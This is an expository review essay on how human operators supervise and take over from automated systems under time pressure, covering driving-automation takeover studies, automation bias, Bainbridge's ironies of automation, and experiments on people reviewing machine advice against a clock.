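# Human intervention in automated decisions under time pressure

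## What it takes to intervene in time

Many automated systems have an operator whom the designers expect to supervise, correct or stop them. Examples include self-steering cars, autopilots, air-defence batteries, diagnostic software and the gates that compare a traveller's face with a passport. Manufacturers and regulators often cite the operator's presence as a reason for calling a system safe. The strength of that reason depends on what the operator can do in the time left after the system errs or reaches its limits. That time can be hours, but it is only seconds in the cases that cause most worry.

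In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulated car that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. The experimenters had told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no watching, and the drivers worked on a visual task on a screen. Then a tone sounded, the vehicle in front swerved aside, and a crash came into view in the driver's own lane, five seconds ahead for half of them and seven for the rest. At that speed, a car covers about 233 metres in seven seconds. Within that distance the driver has to look up, find the wheel, work out what is wrong, choose between braking and moving to the middle lane, check that the middle lane is free, and act.

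The concern is that nobody can weigh all this so quickly, and that people whom automation has left in an advisory role (they may comment on, approve or veto a decision but do not carry out the task) will respond by instinct. Experienced drivers describe something similar. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues had eight Dutch driving assessors think aloud in real traffic jams while a hidden human driver imitated an automated car. When the system signalled them to take over, nearly all of them immediately pressed the takeover buttons and looked for the cause during or after the press. One agreed that it had been a startle reaction. However, the experimenters had told them to respond immediately to urgent signals. They also took over 43 times without a signal, often for reasons they could state, such as a large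 gap opening ahead. They had mostly kept watching the road and had seen those situations develop.

### The roles a person can have

Phil Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes six jobs that people do around automated machines: operating them, supervising them, deciding or approving, responding to incidents, standing by, and maintaining them. Several of these jobs differ in who has to notice a problem. Five roles matter for decisions under time pressure, and they don't correspond exactly to his six.

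Someone who is doing a task makes corrections continuously. A driver who is steering, for example, already knows the car's speed and roughly what traffic is behind, because both mattered a moment ago.

Someone supervising an automated vehicle must notice without prompting that it is about to make a mistake, which requires a driver's knowledge of the road and some idea of where the system tends to fail. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* says that a safe drive can turn fatal within "a handful or two of seconds", while a supervisor who has stopped paying attention can need tens of seconds to understand the scene again. Cameras that check where drivers look help only partly, because, as the European Transport Safety Council's *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* argues, a driver can look at the road without paying attention to it.

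When a person must approve each decision, the system does not act until they respond. In principle they can take as long as they need, but in practice their workload determines how much time they have. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of social-media moderators who must judge within seconds whether a flagged item is harmful. The person must also know enough about the case to disagree with the system's proposal.

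When a person has a veto rather than the power to approve, the machine goes ahead unless they object, so a slow response lets the action through instead of delaying it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, describe the extreme case of an override available for only a split second, when the person may not manage to press the button.

Finally, a person may be free to do something else until alerted to intervene. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for automated cars, calls the required state receptivity and distinguishes it from monitoring, as people can notice a fire alarm without watching it. Receptivity takes little effort before the alert, but the person then has only the notice period to learn most of what an active driver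 already knows.

Some automated systems advise a person, who makes the final decision. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used an algorithm that scored suspects' risk of reoffending, while officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation. The officers frequently followed the score, and the EDPS warns that a decision is in effect automated when someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. In other arrangements, a person advises the system. In an example from SAE International, a driverless car stops before an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises the object as an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does all the driving.

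Robotaxi companies say that such assistants have no responsibility for safety. Koopman disagrees because an answer that changes what the car does can also cause a crash, and that seems right. But the bag example involves little time pressure, because the car has already stopped and can wait for an answer.

### Automation levels in cars

SAE's levels run from 0, no automation, to 5, automation under all conditions a driver could manage. Three of them matter for intervention.

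At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and handle whatever the system misses. Some Level 2 systems, such as Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel. When *The Times* announced BlueCruise in April 2023 as the first driverless car approved for British motorways, Oliver Carsten, professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, objected that the human driver remains responsible for safety at all times.

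Level 3, conditional automation, lets the driver look away. The car drives itself within set limits, such as certain roads, speeds or weather, and the driver must take over when asked. SAE International says the car can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking, but gives no firmer figure. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping first capped these systems at 60 km/h. Bazilinskyy and colleagues recount that a 2022 amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h for cars able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre, the stop or other safe action a vehicle carries out by itself when nobody takes over. At the higher cap, the car can therefore cover more than twice as much road in the same few seconds. SAE's definition does not guarantee a safe stop at Level 3. A car may be able to stop safely where there is a clear shoulder but not where there is none.

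At Level 4, the car must always be able to come to a safe stop on its own, within its limits. The person in the driver's seat is a passenger. The car may offer control, but safety does not depend on anyone accepting it.

The SAE standard was meant to separate Levels 2 and 3 sharply. In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, one of the people who wrote it insisted that there is no such thing as "Level 2-Plus". But the levels describe the role that the design assigns to a person, whatever the person actually does, so a Level 2 driver who ignores the road is still, in SAE's terms, the driver. People can also do more than their role requires. The Dutch assessors were allowed to look away, as at Level 3, but supervised the car as if it were Level 2.

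### The takeover timeline

Four terms describe what happens when a Level 3 car hands back control. The takeover request is the signal by which the system asks the driver to resume control, and it starts the clock. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. The time budget runs from the request until the system reaches its limit or the car hits something, on the assumption that the car holds its lane and speed. The takeover buffer is the remainder, and the manoeuvre itself has to fit inside it. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, write the relation as

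time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

In the motorway experiment, drivers given seven seconds' warning first braked deliberately after 3.1 seconds on average, by which point the car had travelled 103 metres. That left a buffer of 3.9 seconds, or 130 metres at unchanged speed. Hard braking at 8 metres per second squared stops a car from 120 km/h in about 70 metres, so a driver who only brakes has room to spare, though one who still has to check whether the next lane is free has less. With five seconds' warning, the average buffer was 2.9 seconds, only about one second shorter, because the drivers acted faster.

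The University of York's *Considering human/machine interactions* distinguishes takeovers that follow a request from those that don't. Without a request, takeover time is measured from the critical event, such as a car ahead braking, so it includes the time the driver takes to notice. A Level 2 driver has to be ready to take over without a request throughout.

Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. The international standard ISO 21959 defines the end as the start of manual driving. Some researchers take this to mean the point when the driver is physically ready, with hands back on the wheel or after pressing the button that returns control. Others use the driver's first deliberate input. A common threshold, set by Gold and colleagues in 2013, is a steering angle of 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed 10 per cent of the way down. Liang and colleagues prefer deliberate input because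 the time drivers need to get their hands back on the wheel varies little between situations and probably reflects reflex more than thought.

A clock based on physical readiness would have stopped when the Dutch assessors pressed their buttons, although they said they were often still looking for the reason. A clock based on deliberate input comes closer to measuring a decision, but it is also a proxy. Gold's group chose their thresholds because smaller movements only steady the car or barely slow it. However, a startled driver can jerk the wheel well past 2 degrees without deciding to, and the recorded angle doesn't distinguish that from a deliberate turn.

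Experimenters have often used a budget of seven seconds. Liang and colleagues took ten studies that recommended a budget, subtracted the takeover times, and found a mean buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with a mean takeover time of 2.65 seconds. If that is about right, most of the time a driver needs comes after the first deliberate input. However, in eight of the ten studies the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest the researchers had tested, so the six seconds partly reflect what they chose to test.

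Designers cannot freely extend the time drivers have to take over. Giving them ten seconds at 120 km/h requires detecting the problem 333 metres away, which may be beyond the sensors' range. Drivers may also dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

### When an intervention is meaningful

To intervene meaningfully, a person must understand the situation, act in time and be able to improve the outcome. In practice, there are five tests: whether the person has enough time, enough information, the competence to use it, the authority to act, and an available action that affects what happens.

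The tests draw heavily on Sterz and colleagues, who require four things of an effective overseer: causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power requires both the authority to intervene and a means of intervening that works. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted the unemployed into categories, but the EDPS recounts that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Sterz and colleagues call a stop button that does not work a pseudo-option, and a brake pedal is little better once the obstacle is too close. An unattractive option, such as an expensive halt to a whole production line, is different because it still works.

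The person needs enough information to recognise the danger and know which action would avert it, but the information need not be complete. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition, reasoning that it only makes a person more likely to meet the other conditions. When only seconds remain, competence should be assessed separately, since a driver can see the obstacle, hold the wheel and still be unable to control a swerve at motorway speed. Intentions matter more in offices than in driving, because a driver about to hit something rarely lacks the will to avoid it. Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands to welfare recipients, passed many notices without proper review because management rewarded volume.

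A person who fails one test may also feel less sure of meeting the others. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. These are self-reports, so they don't show how much the overseers actually understood.

Whether a reflex can pass the tests is harder to settle. Sterz and colleagues imagine an overseer who hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a worker. They count this as a real decision, though they concede that one might call it an instinctive jolt. The label probably matters less than the situation. In the factory, the only sensible action is to stop the robot, whatever else is happening in the room. On the motorway, the driver can brake or swerve, and a driver acting on reflex does one or the other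 without knowing what is behind or beside the car, which determines which is better.

The speed and quality of an intervention need separate measures. In the motorway experiment, drivers given less warning decided faster but generally worse than those given more. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder for a vehicle in the blind spot. The experimenters had kept the middle lane empty, so a driver who swerved into it without looking still got past the wreck, with as good a takeover time as a driver who had looked.

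## Why theory expects operators to fall behind

Decades before cars could steer themselves, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why a standby operator would struggle. The paper is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can specify in advance, leaving the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it can't cope. By then something has probably gone wrong with the plant, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation tends to leave them with less skill and more work.

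An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Without practice, the timing and size of corrections deteriorate first, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a beginner again. When a reading then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or their own correction was clumsy. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the experience of people who had once run them by hand.

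Even an operator whose skills are intact lacks the sense that the person in control has of what the process is doing and what it will do next. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter or half an hour before their shift to develop this sense. An operator who has to act at once has no time to do so, and acts on minimum information.

Bainbridge concluded from this that if a failure leaves several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut the process down. If it unfolds within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable, she argued, they should not build the plant unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. Between these cases, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised repeatedly on a realistic simulator.

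Most people with a self-steering car still drive by hand some of the time, so their skills should fade more slowly than those of refinery operators who only watch. But unlike those operators, drivers don't get a quarter of an hour to pick up the feel of what is happening before they take over.

Written procedures are an obvious remedy, but they can't cover every fault, so the operator has to fill the gaps. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She also described solutions that enlarge the problems they are meant to solve, and *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends this idea to training, procedures and design in general.

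### Out of the loop

Researchers now call an operator who has lost track of the system and its surroundings "out of the loop". *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) uses the definition from Endsley and Kiris (1995), in which the operator has lost one or more levels of situation awareness. The three levels are perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a driver sees brake lights come on ahead, understands that the lane is blocked, and predicts that the van behind will be alongside before there is time to move over. Each level depends on the one before it, so a driver who misses the brake lights can't do the rest.

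A person can also perceive information correctly but misunderstand it. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, its pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. According to an account quoted in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (Mosier, 2009), the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same two digits meant 3,300 feet per minute.

Endsley and Kiris had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Low awareness went with slower decisions after the failure, and they thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the low awareness. That seems plausible. To steer a car, a driver has to keep forecasting where it will be, because each movement of the wheel depends on the forecast. Someone who only watches can get by without forecasting, by comparing what they see with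 what is normal.

Attention also declines with time. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, which found that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making people keep a log doesn't solve this, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Gouraud and colleagues add that people's minds wander 24 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the study, and more often during easy, familiar or long tasks. In one flight-simulator experiment they review, pilots with more automation and nothing to do thought about unrelated things instead of planning ahead.

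Accident and incident reports seem to support the theory, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. A review of American aviation reports found a probable failure of vigilance in 77 per cent of the incidents where over-reliance on automation was suspected. Because the figure covers only those incidents, it doesn't measure how often pilots with reliable automation stop paying attention.

### Why people stop checking

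Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Even operators who are neither lazy nor in awe of computers can develop it, because checking takes attention they could use elsewhere and helps only when the machine is wrong. Each time a check confirms the machine's answer, the next check seems less worthwhile.

An early experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, which Gouraud and colleagues describe, fits this account. Participants in a simple flight simulation found more than 70 per cent of engine faults when they monitored the engines by hand. Their detection rate fell substantially when an automatic system did the monitoring and they had two other tasks, but not when supervising the system was their only job. So the participants could catch the faults, but they had moved their attention to the tasks that seemed to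 need it.

Engström, Bärgman and colleagues (2017), in *Great expectations*, describe the same process in terms of confidence. In their account, the brain continually predicts what it will sense next, and people look around mainly to reduce uncertainty about those predictions. A driver who is nearly certain that the car will stay in its lane learns almost nothing by watching it do so. As a reverse case, they cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Crashes fell significantly, although many people had expected more, and took two years to return to their old level. Engström and colleagues attribute the drop to drivers no longer trusting their own predictions and therefore taking more care.

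Supervisors are therefore likely to be less attentive when a system is more reliable. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the automation conundrum, in which operators' situation awareness falls as a system becomes more reliable and robust, and they become less likely to be able to take over when needed. Better automation can still improve results overall, because the conundrum concerns only what happens once the system has failed. Suppose a system makes 100 errors a year and its operator catches 60 of them. If an improved version makes 10 errors and the operator catches only 2, the number that get through still falls from 40 to 8. But the operator now contributes very little, and a manufacturer who still assumed a 60 per cent catch rate would be badly wrong, because the rate has fallen to 20 per cent.

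Operators face a further difficulty when they review a machine's judgements rather than its steering. Bainbridge pointed out that companies often install a computer because it can weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The reviewer then can't retrace the decision in real time and can only check whether the result looks acceptable. It is not obvious why someone whose judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision should be able to tell when to overrule it.

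### Deciding on noisy evidence

Operators start at a disadvantage because they have been out of the loop. Evidence accumulation models describe what happens between that start and the first action. They assume that noisy evidence arrives gradually, the brain adds it up, and the person acts when the total reaches a threshold. *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation* (Goodridge, Billington and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with a simpler idea, in which the driver responds as soon as the error at that moment is large enough. If evidence accumulates, a small error that persists can also trigger a response.

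For braking, the main evidence is looming, the growth of the car ahead in the driver's field of view. The angle that the car fills, divided by the rate at which the angle is growing, gives roughly the time left before a collision. The inverse of that number therefore rises as the danger does. Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, use the equation

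dA/dt = k × ε(t) − m + noise,

where A is the accumulated case for braking, ε is the looming that the driver did not expect, k is how strongly it counts, and m stands for all the other evidence for and against braking. The driver brakes when A passes 1.

In this model, a driver's reaction time varies. When the car ahead brakes hard, looming is steep, A rises quickly, and the driver responds sooner. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found a comparable pattern for steering. The delay before drivers corrected a failure depended on how severe it was, and also on how much else they had to think about.

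A deadline can also speed up a decision by lowering the threshold. The braking equation keeps its threshold at 1, but general models of choice let it vary because people in a hurry settle for less evidence.

This example uses invented numbers. A driver has to decide whether the middle lane is free. Every quarter of a second the driver gets one cue, such as a shape in the mirror or a gap between headlights, and each cue points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. The driver decides once the cues for one answer outnumber the cues for the other by a set margin.

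| Margin required | Average time to decide | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cues | 1.6 seconds | 7% |
| 2 cues | 0.9 seconds | 16% |
| 1 cue | 0.25 seconds | 30% |

Lowering the margin from three to one saves about 1.35 seconds but quadruples the error rate. Suppose another driver also requires a margin of three but has been watching the mirrors, and so starts one cue ahead in favour of the right answer. That driver decides in about 1.1 seconds on average and is wrong about 3 per cent of the time. Being in the loop can therefore improve both speed and accuracy, which someone out of the loop has to trade against each other.

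A driver taking over from automation has to do more than add up cues. In *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues describe three processes that run in parallel: the hands and feet return to the controls, the eyes return to the road, and the driver decides what to do. The slowest process determines how long the takeover takes. That is probably the decision in most cases, but a driver who is eating may know what to do before finding somewhere to put the food. Their review of the experiments found that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving, but later. They consider evidence accumulation a promising way to model this.

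### Reacting to broken expectations

The term ε in the braking equation covers only unexpected looming. One example Engström and colleagues give for their predictive account is a real near-crash. A driver was approaching a truck that was about to leave the road. The truck grew rapidly in view, but the driver did not slow down, presumably expecting it to be gone in time. But another vehicle was blocking the exit, so the truck stopped. The driver's reaction would be timed as slow, although on the predictive account there was nothing to react to until the truck failed to leave.

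A driver using adaptive cruise control, which brakes for the car in front, similarly expects some looming when that car slows down, and then expects the system to brake. If the system silently fails, the early looming fits this pattern and gives the driver little evidence of a problem. A driver who has stopped monitoring altogether is worse off, because they must rebuild their expectations before anything can violate them. Engström and colleagues use this to explain why drivers of Level 3 cars take so long to resume control.

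Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested the idea with 49 drivers, who followed a van at 100 km/h in a simulator. In the first drive they had ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and never brakes for traffic. In the second they had adaptive cruise control. The van braked six times in each drive, and in the second drive the system did not respond two of those times and gave no warning. Drivers braked significantly later when the adaptive system failed than they did with ordinary cruise control, when they knew they had to brake themselves. When asked afterwards what had alerted them, 27 drivers said the system had not responded as they expected, and nine had not noticed a failure.

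Lower alertness could produce the same delay. In the equation, that would mean a smaller k, which gives looming less weight. This version fitted the data slightly better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. But it also predicts that the delay shrinks markedly as the van brakes harder, and the experiment found no significant sign of that. Drivers were quicker at the second failure than at the first, which fits a change of expectation. However, everyone drove with the adaptive system second, so tiredness may have played a part, and I don't consider the matter settled.

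Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars on ordinary roads. They used the drivers' braking after takeovers to model how a human would follow the car ahead, then applied the model to the period before each takeover. Takeovers were more likely when the automated car closed the gap with more looming than the model would have produced. This fits the idea that drivers step in when events depart from what they expect. But the model represents human driving, and a driver who knows the system well may expect it to brake later than a person would.

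### Instinct and expertise

Critics sometimes say that standby operators' responses are instinctive rather than rational, and a few of them are. When a car suddenly turns its own steering wheel to avoid a crash, the movement stretches the driver's arm muscles, a reflex in the spinal cord contracts them, and the driver steers back towards the danger. Engström and colleagues suggest that a gentler or more familiar intervention might avoid this.

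Most fast responses at the wheel are learned. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth and needs little conscious attention, like keeping a car in its lane. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a type of situation and applies a known response, such as pulling over when the oil warning lights up. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits, so the person reasons from an understanding of how things work. With practice, people move tasks from the knowledge-based level towards the skill-based one. Bainbridge adds that the level also depends on how uncertain the surroundings are, so a person may do the same task by reflex one day and by reasoning another.

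The psychologist Gary Klein made the case for fast decisions by experts. In his account of recognition-primed decisions, which grew out of studies of fire commanders, an experienced person recognises a familiar kind of situation, and a workable action comes to mind with it. They may briefly imagine carrying it out, and if they see no problem, they act without comparing a list of options. Mosier describes something similar in pilots. Beginners decide when to start their descent by combining calculations with what they see outside, while experienced pilots can recognise the right moment by looking out of the window.

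A decision made in one second can still be a good one. A person who brakes at once because they have seen the same situation many times is drawing on a great deal of evidence, most of it gathered earlier, so the decision should count as rational even without deliberation on the spot.

But this reply holds only if the person has met the situation often, found out soon afterwards whether the response was right, and now faces a case that resembles the earlier ones. The last condition failed for drivers in Sweden and Finland, who had learned over years of right turns to look left, where the traffic came from. When two-way cycle lanes became common, cyclists also came from the right, and Engström and colleagues recount that the drivers' fast, practised scanning missed some of them.

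Failures of reliable automation seldom meet these conditions. Such failures are rare, so few operators get to practise handling them. Feedback is poor because, as Bainbridge notes, an automatic controller can compensate for a developing fault and hide it until it is beyond control. The cases are also often unfamiliar, since designers have usually dealt with the familiar ones, and simulators help only with faults that someone has thought of. In a modern cockpit, the cues are also less suited to recognition. Mosier argues that pilots have to reason about whether modes, settings and displays are consistent, and a wrong mode is not as visibly wrong as a bad approach to a runway.

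Driving is a partial exception. The automation failure may be new to the driver, but the danger the driver then faces is often familiar, such as a car braking ahead. The driver has a practised response to that, which may be why McDonald and colleagues found takeovers so similar to manual emergencies. But the driver lacks the few seconds of context that would normally come before the response. That context matters most when the driver has to choose between braking and swerving, as in the motorway experiment.

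### Predictions for the later evidence

If these theories are right, people who review a machine's output should catch a smaller share of its errors as the machine becomes more reliable, especially when they have other work to do. Finding that reviewers catch the same share regardless of reliability would be evidence against the account of automation bias given here.

Other takeover studies should find that drivers with less warning respond faster but less accurately, as they did in the motorway experiment, and that they put their hands back on the wheel before they understand the situation. Practice should help, but mostly with the kind of failure they practised, and drivers should handle their first surprise worse than later ones. Experiments that repeat the same failure many times will therefore tend to overestimate how well operators perform.

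If drivers respond late mainly because their alertness is low, keeping them awake and watching the road should remove most of the delay. But if the main reason is that they expect the car to deal with hazards, some should watch a hazard approach and still respond too late. Volvo's test-track experiments tested this second possibility.

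## Experiments on people who review machine advice against the clock

Reviewing a machine's advice on a screen is one of the simplest forms of intervention, because the reviewer has nothing to steer and knows that a decision is due. Experimenters can set the time limit, plant errors in the advice, and compare people's answers before and after they see it. If time pressure is why reviewers miss the machine's mistakes, tighter limits should make them accept more of them.

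### Matching faces in two, five or ten seconds

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an online experiment with 129 American adults. Each participant saw 78 pairs of photographs and judged whether both showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for two, five or ten seconds. The participant gave a first answer, saw a face-recognition system's verdict, and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again.

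The researchers simulated the system by altering the output of a real one. The real system had classified every pair correctly, so they reversed its classification of six borderline pairs, two at each time limit. They told participants the resulting accuracy, which was 92.3 per cent. The table's figures for accuracy before advice are derived from the published averages.

| Time on screen | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Relative fall in accuracy when the system was wrong |
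|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 44.4% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 31.1% |

The advice helped at every time limit, and it helped most at two seconds, where people's own answers were worst. But the average reviewer still scored about 13 points below the 92.3 per cent they would have got by always copying the system. The published counts roughly explain the gap, because participants introduced more than seven errors for each one they corrected. They ended with the right answer in about 200 of the 774 cases where the system was wrong, and with the wrong answer in about 1,550 of the 9,288 cases where it was right.

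When the system was wrong, many people abandoned a correct first answer. They abandoned about 44 of every 100 correct first answers with a two-second limit and about 31 with a ten-second limit. This difference was not statistically significant, so it does not establish that more time protects people. However, each participant saw only two system errors at each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

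An earlier version of the study, with easier faces, produced effects in the expected direction, but none was significant. Hua and colleagues suspected that its participants had done too well unaided for the advice to make much difference, so they used harder faces the second time. Their explanation is reasonable, but a result that appears only with harder faces is less robust than the paper's title suggests.

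The title's claim about reliance is also open to question. Participants changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of pairs at two seconds and 14.8 per cent at ten. But as the researchers acknowledge, people whose first answers are worse will disagree with a good system more often. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that participants changed their answer in about half of disagreements at two seconds and slightly less than half at ten, so most of the extra switching came from extra disagreements.

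People's doubt about their first answer seems to have mattered more than the time limit. Those who had called their first answer a guess switched to the system's answer on 30 per cent of pairs when it was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong. Those who had been "definitely" sure switched on 6.7 per cent in both cases. Once the faces had disappeared, people could check the system's answer only against their memory. The limit applied to viewing the faces, and people could take as long as they liked to answer, so a tighter limit reduced the evidence they had but not their time to weigh the advice.

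### How to measure reliance

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a reviewer trusts a machine too much or too little. For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist estimates that 40 per cent of the cells in an image are tumour cells, the software suggests 60, and the pathologist settles on 50, the weight given to the advice is 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. A weight of 0.5 is roughly sensible if the adviser is about as good as the person and independent of them. Earlier research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found that people typically move only about 30 per cent of the way towards the advice.

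A yes-or-no decision has no halfway point, so it needs a different approach. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, use two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed in 2023:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one) / (all cases where the person began wrong and the AI was right)

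relative self-reliance = (cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice) / (all cases where the person began right and the AI was wrong)

For example, an officer might check 100 passports with a system's help. In 20 cases the officer is wrong at first and the system is right, and the officer switches to the system's answer in 12, which gives an AI reliance of 0.6. In 5 cases the officer is right at first and the system is wrong, and the officer keeps the original answer in 2, which gives a self-reliance of 0.4. An officer who always follows the system would score 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and one who never follows it would score the reverse.

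The counts from the face-matching experiment imply an AI reliance of about 0.5 and a self-reliance of about 0.6. Participants could barely distinguish helpful advice from misleading advice, since they rejected about half of the advice that would have corrected them and about 60 per cent of the advice that would have misled them.

### Pathologists on a ten-second timer

Those participants were members of the public, and experts might do better. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tested 28 people who handle tissue samples professionally, 25 of them pathologists. More than half had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the output of a real detection model that was highly accurate on only about half of the images. For half of the images in each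 round, a ten-second timer ran, and the picture blurred after three-quarters of the time. Participants could still answer after the timer ran out.

The average weight on the advice was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it, a small but significant difference. However, the researchers used a variant of the measure that stays between 0 and 1:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|).

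This variant ignores the direction in which an estimate moves. If the pathologist in the earlier example had moved from 40 to 35, away from the suggested 60, the score would still be 5/30, or about 0.17. The pathologists had also made their first estimates two weeks earlier, so the score counts some ordinary inconsistency as reliance, and a timer may well make people less consistent. The 2026 paper by Rosbach and colleagues partly addresses this by reanalysing the same experiment with a regression that estimates separate weights for the pathologist's first estimate and for the advice. The advice again had more weight under the timer, though still slightly less than the pathologists' own estimates. A modest increase in reliance is therefore believable.

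It is less clear whether the increase did harm. The reanalysis treated a judgement as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25 per cent threshold needed for a genetic test. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7 per cent of all aided estimates, and the timer did not make this more frequent. The errors in these cases were larger under the timer, but there were only about 40 such cases among the 560 estimates. Overall, the software improved accuracy and offset some of the damage that the timer did to unaided estimates. More experienced participants relied on it less.

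Rosbach and colleagues also report in the 2024 paper that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, here the tendency to accept wrong advice that matches one's own mistake. They had expected the opposite. They measured how fast the gap between the final answer and the advice grew as the advice moved further from the first estimate. This slope was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it. But the slope would also be lower if pathologists gave all advice more weight, so this may be the same increase in reliance measured another way.

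### Rushing without deferring

Time pressure can make people's decisions worse without making them rely on the machine. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or ten seconds to find a gun or knife in an X-ray image of a bag. Participants uncovered the image piece by piece with the mouse, so the experimenters could record how much of it each person inspected. For half of the bags, an aid indicated in advance whether it had found a threat. It was right 85 per cent of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms.

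Accuracy fell from 90.4 per cent with ten seconds to 83.7 per cent with five, mostly because people missed more weapons. But the shorter limit did not make them depend more on the aid. The aid lowered accuracy slightly, from 88.3 to 86.3 per cent. People could do better than the aid on their own, so they had little reason to depend on it. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments, which did find more dependence under pressure, had used much tighter limits. Dependence may therefore rise only when people under time pressure are clearly less accurate than the machine, as the face-matching participants were at every limit.

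In the luggage task, people under pressure stopped looking sooner when a bag contained no weapon. They also relied on where weapons usually appeared. Most weapons were in one quarter of the image, and with five seconds, participants were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was there than when it was elsewhere. This gap disappeared with ten seconds. Like experts' learned responses, this shortcut fails when a case doesn't resemble earlier ones.

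Haduong and Smith asked 302 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. The AI's advice was wrong half the time. In one condition, workers earned 50 cents for each correct answer. In another, they also lost 80 cents for each wrong one, and in a third, they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus. Workers in the timed condition took only about 20 seconds on average.

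The timer most clearly affected workers who also received explanations written by ChatGPT. Both their AI reliance and their self-reliance fell significantly, which suggests that hurried workers became worse at telling good advice from bad. The researchers attribute the fall to workers leaning on the AI, as one worker described doing, but that would have raised the measure of AI reliance. Workers threatened with losing money spent 40 per cent longer on their first answer and 10 per cent longer on the advice, but their decisions did not consistently improve.

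### Trained clinicians in simulated emergencies

Emergency clinicians are trained to decide quickly, so studying them better shows what practised operators can do. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 clinicians from six health systems. They listened to accounts of injured patients and decided against a countdown whether each needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. They had no help with some patients. For others, a screen summarised the findings as they came in, and for a third set it also gave a recommendation after the account ended. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

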